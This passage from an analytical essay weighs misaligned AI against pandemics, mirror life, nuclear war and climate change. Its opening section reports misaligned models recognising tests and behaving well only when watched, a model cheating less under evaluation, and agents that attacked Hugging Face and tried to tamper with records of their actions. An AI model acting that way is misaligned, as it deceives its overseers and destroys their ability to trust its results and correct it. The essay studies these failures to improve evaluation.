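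Newer models' reasoning is also becoming a less dependable guide to what they are doing.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose there are 200 models, 100 aligned and 100 misaligned. Aligned models pass a test 95% of the time, and misaligned ones pass it 20% of the time. Then 95 aligned models and 20 misaligned ones will pass, so a model that passes has a 95/115, or 83%, chance of being aligned.

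Now suppose the misaligned models recognise the test and behave well, so that 80% of them pass. Then 95 aligned models and 80 misaligned ones pass, and a model that passes has only a 95/175, or 54%, chance of being aligned. A pass looks the same as before, but it is now almost no evidence of alignment.

If p is the probability of alignment before the test, a is the pass rate of aligned models and b is the pass rate of misaligned ones, the probability after a pass is

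pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Even when 80% of misaligned models pass a test, a failure lowers the probability that a model is aligned from 50% to 20%. Audits can therefore remain good at exposing misaligned models even when passing one is only weak evidence of alignment.

If the results were independent, about nine passes on the weak test would provide as much evidence as one pass on the strong one. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it, so nine similar tests may provide little more evidence than one.

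The figures for Fable 5.2 show how large the effect could be. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to never cheat or to cheat as often as Fable 5.2, and the model then completes ten independent tasks without cheating. If it didn't know about the test, the chance that it never cheats rises from 50% to 98%, because a model that cheats 34% of the time would rarely complete all ten without cheating. If it did know, the chance rises to only 67%, because a model that cheats 7% of the time would complete all ten without cheating almost half the time.

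Researchers can make tests more informative by lowering the pass rate of misaligned models, for example by using more realistic tests or looking for hidden goals inside the model. They also need to keep the pass rate of aligned models high. If aligned models pass only 46% of the time because they misunderstand the test, and misaligned models pass 20% of the time, a pass raises confidence that a model is aligned from 50% to just 70%.

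Weak tests also leave people who disagree about as far apart as before. Suppose an optimist thinks a model is 90% likely to be aligned and a pessimist thinks it is 10% likely. If the model passes the strong test, they should move to 98% and 35%, but if it passes the weak one, they should move only to 91% and 12%.

### Whether the results apply to superintelligence

Researchers read the evidence in opposite ways. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, thinks models are becoming more aligned with every iteration, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* In *AI #197*, thezvi sees no reason to think anyone could align a superintelligence.

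Both could be right, because Leike doesn't claim that people know how to align systems more intelligent than themselves. In 2023 he and Sutskever wrote that existing methods would not work for superintelligence, because they depend on people being able to supervise the AI. Anthropic made the same point by comparing it to chess, where a novice can't easily spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

Leike instead hopes to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, which he calls a "much easier" problem. That AI could help align a stronger one, which could help align the next. If this worked at every stage, people would never have to supervise a superintelligence directly. The experiment with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 is a small step in this direction.

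The plan's weakness is that people have to know when to trust the AI researcher. If it has a hidden fault and can tell when it is being tested, it may pass the tests and then build the same fault into its successor. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this danger because benchmark results showed whether a method worked, but nobody has a benchmark for whether a superintelligence would keep obeying people once it could disobey without risk to itself.

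Whether today's alignment results carry over to superintelligence depends on how it would fail. If it would fail in the same ways as present models, only more seriously, each generation that stays aligned is a reason to expect that the next will too. But if some failures appear only once a system can overpower people, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, no experiment on a weaker system can rule them out.

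Some faults that people once expected only from very advanced AI have appeared early. Models already recognise tests, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Pessimists can reasonably claim to have predicted these faults, but their early appearance also lets researchers study them in systems that people can still switch off. That makes alignment more tractable than it would be if the first deceptive system were also the first superintelligence.

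Developers could test whether alignment is tractable by predicting, before they train each new model, how often it will misbehave in real use, and then letting outsiders check the predictions. Several accurate predictions in a row would be much better evidence than a rising test score. The next million dollars may also be better spent on improving tests than on another training method, because nobody can tell which methods work as long as misaligned models can also pass the tests.

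## What evidence would show that another risk dominates

Even if nobody makes progress on alignment, another danger might turn out to be worse than misaligned AI. People who put AI first should therefore be able to say what evidence about pandemics, nuclear war or the climate would change their minds.

### How far each danger would have to move

On Ord's figures, engineered pandemics would have to become three times as dangerous to match misaligned AI, and nuclear war and climate change would each have to become a hundred times as dangerous. On the superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk, the risk from nuclear war would have to rise only fivefold to match AI, but the risk from engineered pathogens would have to rise 38-fold. The estimate for AI could also fall. If Ord halved his figure for AI and raised his figure for pandemics by half, both would be 5%.

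In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the news on pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new numbers, because he had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none of the risks had moved that far. Nuclear war and climate change therefore remain far below AI in his estimates. But the risk from pandemics only had to triple to match the risk from AI, so it could have overtaken AI without changing Ord's rounded numbers.

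### Engineered pandemics

For an engineered pathogen to end humanity, someone has to make it and release it, and it has to reach almost everyone and kill nearly all of them. The last two steps are the hardest. A disease that killed 99.9% of people would leave 8 million alive, many of them on islands or in remote settlements. Broad and Metz write that a gallon of anthrax could end human life if "suitably distributed", but an attacker would have to deliver it to everybody, because anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another.

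Making a pathogen is getting easier. Ord points out that people with less skill and simpler laboratories can repeat breakthroughs in biotechnology soon after they are made. Very few people want to cause a catastrophe, but the more people who could, the more likely it is that one of them will try. On Ord's figures, tripling the number who could would make the risk from pandemics equal to the risk from AI, if all the pandemic risk came from such people and the newcomers were as competent as the rest, which they probably wouldn't be.

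AI could make newcomers more competent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that scientists use to deliver genes. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them instructions. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

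Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55%), but that difference could also have been due to chance. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The result offers limited reassurance because so few people finished. Experts and superforecasters had expected 12% to finish without AI and 27% with it. At the rates Hong and colleagues saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By combining all five tasks, they estimated that AI made novices about 1.3 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35. If all of Ord's 3.3% risk came from novices and rose in proportion to their chance of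 success, it would become 4.4%, or 7.8% at the top of the range, which is still below his 10% for AI.

But the trial used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image. On the other hand, the trial gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, so finishing that work would not show that someone could make a dangerous virus alone. If the trial were repeated with current models and AI made novices five times as likely to finish, that would be a strong reason to put pandemics above misaligned AI. Similar evidence about trained biologists would matter more, because they are already closer to being able to cause a catastrophe.

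Better defences would have the opposite effect. If each infected person would normally infect R others, and protective measures block a share c of those infections, the outbreak shrinks when

R(1 − c) < 1.

With an R of 3, people have to block just over two-thirds of infections, and with an R of 10 they have to block more than 90%. Ord was struck by how rarely Covid spread on planes, which filter their air well. Offices and schools could install similar filters, or germ-killing ultraviolet lamps that may be safe for skin and eyes. He also hopes laboratories will sequence all the genetic material in samples of waste water or airport air to spot unfamiliar pathogens as they spread. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found 30 days earlier is about a thousandth of the size.

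Vaccines can also be developed faster now. The mumps vaccine, usually cited as the fastest before Covid, took about four years, while several Covid vaccines were ready within one. Clean air and early detection give people time to make a vaccine, and neither helps an attacker. But Ord found spending on defences against the next pandemic disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. If that continued, falling barriers to an attack would move pandemics up the ranking faster.

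### Mirror life

Some biologists fear that these defences would not stop a mirror bacterium. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones, whereas a mirror bacterium would have all such molecules reversed.

Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had once hoped to, argued that nobody should. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, describe how a release could become a disaster:

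1. A mirror bacterium gets out of a laboratory, through an accident or because someone releases it.
2. It lives on nutrients that have no handedness, which are common in nature.
3. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria mostly can't attack it, so it spreads through soil and water.
4. It enters people, animals and plants through small wounds or the lungs, as ordinary bacteria do all the time. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they respond weakly, and the infection may be fatal.

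A virus usually dies out once it has no one left to infect. Mirror bacteria could persist in the environment and infect survivors years later, including people who had hidden on an island. They could also kill crops. If all four steps are right, mirror bacteria are a more plausible cause of extinction than an ordinary pandemic. Adamala and colleagues thought mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people, but nobody could use them widely enough to protect whole ecosystems.

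Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that experts expect mirror life to be another 10 to 30 years away and that no research group is known to be trying to create it. Scientists can make mirror enzymes but not the complicated structures that assemble a cell's other parts. AI might speed this up, although *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that current models are poor at predicting how mirror molecules behave because there is little data to train them on.

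The third and fourth steps are also uncertain. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that nobody can confirm that mirror bacteria would outcompete natural ones, or infect many species, without first making some. The article also describes SpudCell, a synthetic cell that researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled from non-living chemicals in 2026. The cell copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations. SpudCell is not mirror life, but someone who could build a complete ordinary cell from parts might be able to build a mirror cell the same way.

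Governments have responded unusually early. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" in March 2026, according to United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology*, and a UNESCO committee asked for a worldwide moratorium. In July, the United States Government (2026) stopped federal funding for the life sciences research it considers most dangerous. Wain-Hobson reports in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that a footnote to the ban mentions mirror organisms. However, no binding global prohibition exists, and the funding ban doesn't stop privately funded work.

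As a rough calculation, suppose there is an 80% chance that someone could build mirror life this century, and a 50% chance that a release would be an existential catastrophe. To match Ord's 10% estimate for AI, there would have to be a 25% chance that someone who could build it did so and let it out. That seems high while almost every expert opposes building it, but it would seem less so if a government began a secret programme to build it.

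A working mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that makes a cell's proteins, could be a clearer warning. According to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), some scientists already think nobody should build one. But in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect few reliable warning signs and think containment may become impossible once the first organism exists. Waiting for proof that mirror life is more dangerous than AI would therefore be a bad plan. Experiments on how immune systems react to mirror molecules could provide earlier evidence in either direction without anyone building a mirror organism.

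### Nuclear war

A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and far more through hunger. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect called nuclear winter. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Other researchers think much less soot would rise high enough to block sunlight for years.

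Even the estimate of 5 billion deaths leaves roughly 3 billion survivors. To cause extinction, the famine would also have to kill everyone in places like New Zealand, which is far from the likely targets and exports most of the food it produces. Ord gives this as a reason for his low estimate of the risk. He knows of no scientific account of how a war with present arsenals would kill everyone, and no solid account of how it would permanently end civilisation.

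War has become more likely since Ord wrote *The Precipice*. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to fighting each other than he had expected. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and China has been adding warheads quickly. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, stopped funding that work. The world has around 12,000 warheads, down from about 70,000 in 1986, but Ord expects the number to rise.

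Whether a higher chance of nuclear war could make it a greater risk than AI depends on whose forecasts one uses. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear war would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.074% chance that it would cause extinction, which implies that about one such war in 54 would kill everyone. At that rate, the chance of such a war would have to rise to about 21% for the risk of extinction from nuclear war to match the 0.38% they gave for AI. The use of a nuclear weapon in a war between major powers might persuade many of them to raise their estimate that far.

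A higher chance of war could not by itself put nuclear war above AI in Ord's ranking. Even if a war of that size were certain, a one in 54 chance that it would kill everyone makes the risk less than 2%, compared with his 10% for AI. To rank nuclear war higher, someone who accepts his figure for AI would need evidence that such a war is much more lethal than scientists think, for example because the soot would stay in the atmosphere for decades.

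### Climate change

The danger from climate change depends on how much carbon people emit, how much warming it causes and how much damage the warming does. Ord thinks the first two have become less worrying. Many of the most frightening predictions assumed emissions on the highest of four standard paths, but the world now seems to be heading between the two lowest. Scientists have also narrowed their estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if carbon dioxide doubled. They used to think it was probably between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance that it was higher. They now think it is probably between 2.5°C and 4°C, with only a 5% chance that it is above 5°C.

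Much of the existential risk came from the possibility that both numbers would be high. If S is the sensitivity and C the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, the eventual warming from carbon dioxide is roughly

S × log₂(C / 280),

because the concentration was about 280 before industrialisation. On the highest path it reaches about 936 by 2100, and on the second lowest about 538. With a sensitivity of 5°C, the first gives 8.7°C of warming and the second gives 4.7°C. With a sensitivity of 3°C, they give 5.2°C and 2.8°C.

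More recent figures are consistent with this. In 2025, the UN Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century. Warming first exceeded 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels for a full calendar year in 2024, and 2.8°C would do terrible harm. But people live in climates that differ by far more than 3°C, and it is hard to see how this much warming would kill everyone.

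The risk could be a hundred times higher only if scientists have missed something. One candidate is the breakup of low clouds over the oceans. In a 2019 simulation by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, these clouds broke up once carbon dioxide passed about 1,200 parts per million, which added roughly 8°C of warming. The world is not heading for that concentration. Strong evidence that the clouds would break up at 550 parts per million would be a reason to reconsider the ranking, though people might still survive near the poles.

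### Dangers nobody has identified

Ord gives unforeseen dangers a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, so that estimate would also have to triple to match his estimate for AI. The best available evidence would be how often new dangers turn up, since nobody can observe an unforeseen one. Scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, yet nobody analysed it thoroughly until 2024. If biologists or physicists found two or three more dangers as serious as mirror life in the next twenty years, people should conclude that many others remain to be found.

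### If AI stopped improving

Other risks could also overtake AI if AI stopped improving. Ord suggested in 2024 that this might happen with language models. Learning from human writing quickly brings their abilities towards the human level, but they may stay there unless developers find a new approach. An AI no better than an ordinary professional would have great difficulty overpowering humanity.

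Ord was also encouraged that language models were not inherently agents, so the older stories about a machine pursuing a goal did not directly apply to them. Both reassurances are weaker now that companies build agents from language models and AI has advanced faster in mathematics than superforecasters expected.

AI progress could still plateau. Suppose there is a 90% chance that advanced AI arrives this century and an 11% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe if it does, which together give roughly Ord's 10%. Engineered pandemics, at 3.3%, would become the greater risk if the chance of arrival fell below about 30%. One disappointing model should not persuade anyone that it had fallen that far, but five years of almost no progress might, if developers had used vastly more computing power and tried new methods.

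This would postpone the risk from AI without removing it. At 3.3% per century, the risk from engineered pandemics would take about three hundred years to add up to 10%. So even during a plateau lasting decades, someone who cares about the whole future and expects people to build advanced AI eventually might still think AI was the larger danger. But they would have more time to work on AI risk and a stronger reason to deal with pandemics first.

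### The case for worrying more about viruses

Etzioni told Broad and Metz that an escaped virus worried him far more than an escaped AI. He was comparing disasters that kill millions, and at that scale history supports him. The 1918 influenza, HIV and Covid each killed millions, and no AI has killed nearly as many. Dangerous germs also escape from laboratories. In 1978, smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a woman who worked in the same building, and Ord says credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid came from a laboratory. Nobody can recall an escaped virus the way a company can still switch off an AI agent that misbehaves.

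Superforecasters think AI is only slightly more likely than pathogens to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 (2.13%, against 1.8% for engineered and natural pathogens together), but about 32 times as likely to cause extinction. So someone can agree with Etzioni about viruses that kill millions and still think AI is more likely to kill everyone. Etzioni could reject the forecasts for AI, since he thinks dangerous systems are "very far away".

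James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, suggests why people might rank AI too high. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," he told Broad and Metz, citing people who fear flying more than driving. This may well explain some of the public alarm about AI, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

Some lists of global threats hardly mention misaligned AI. The Global Challenges Foundation's report for 2026 covers climate change, biodiversity loss, weapons of mass destruction, asteroids and the use of AI in military decisions, according to Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025). The report deals with threats that could devastate large parts of the world, and several environmental specialists helped write it. Ecological collapse is a reasonable priority for a report with that scope, but someone who cares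 mainly about humanity's survival would need to see a much clearer path from it to extinction before making it a priority.

### A pathogen designed by AI and released by people

*How AI could put humanity at risk*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes a scenario from the research organisation RAND in which people create a new pathogen in a laboratory and release it in several places at once. RAND noted that AI could transform the design of such pathogens, but expected people to carry out the attack. If AI designed the pathogen, the deaths could be attributed to a pandemic, to misuse of AI or to both.

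They would count as misalignment only if the developer had trained the AI to refuse such requests and it helped anyway. If the developer had not tried to prevent this, or the user had removed the safeguard, the AI would have been aligned with whoever controlled it.

Which danger ranks first can depend on how we classify the risks. Suppose AI raises the risk of an engineered pandemic from 3.3% to 12%, while the risk from misaligned AI stays at 10%. The most likely catastrophe would then be a pandemic that people caused on purpose or by accident, so alignment would no longer be the answer to the largest risk. AI would still rank first if we counted all the harm it makes possible.

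For deciding what to do, it is more useful to ask which measures would prevent the deaths.

| Measure | People design and release the pathogen | AI designs it and people release it | Misaligned AI designs and releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking orders for synthetic DNA | Helps | Helps | Helps, unless the AI finds a way round |
| Clean air and early detection | Helps | Helps | Helps, but the AI could choose another weapon |
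| Training AI to refuse dangerous requests | No effect | Helps, if users can't undo it | Little effect |
| Making AI reliably do what its developers intend | No effect | Makes refusals more dependable | Prevents it, if the developers mean well |

DNA checks and clean air help whether a person or an AI designed the pathogen, so people can pay for them without settling how to classify the danger. The classification matters more for rules about AI. The American policy of July 2026 covers computer research that leads to a dangerous organism, but Wain-Hobson reports that it mostly leaves purely computational work alone. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), but the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. A government that treats the danger as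 just a laboratory matter may therefore step in only after an AI has supplied the design.
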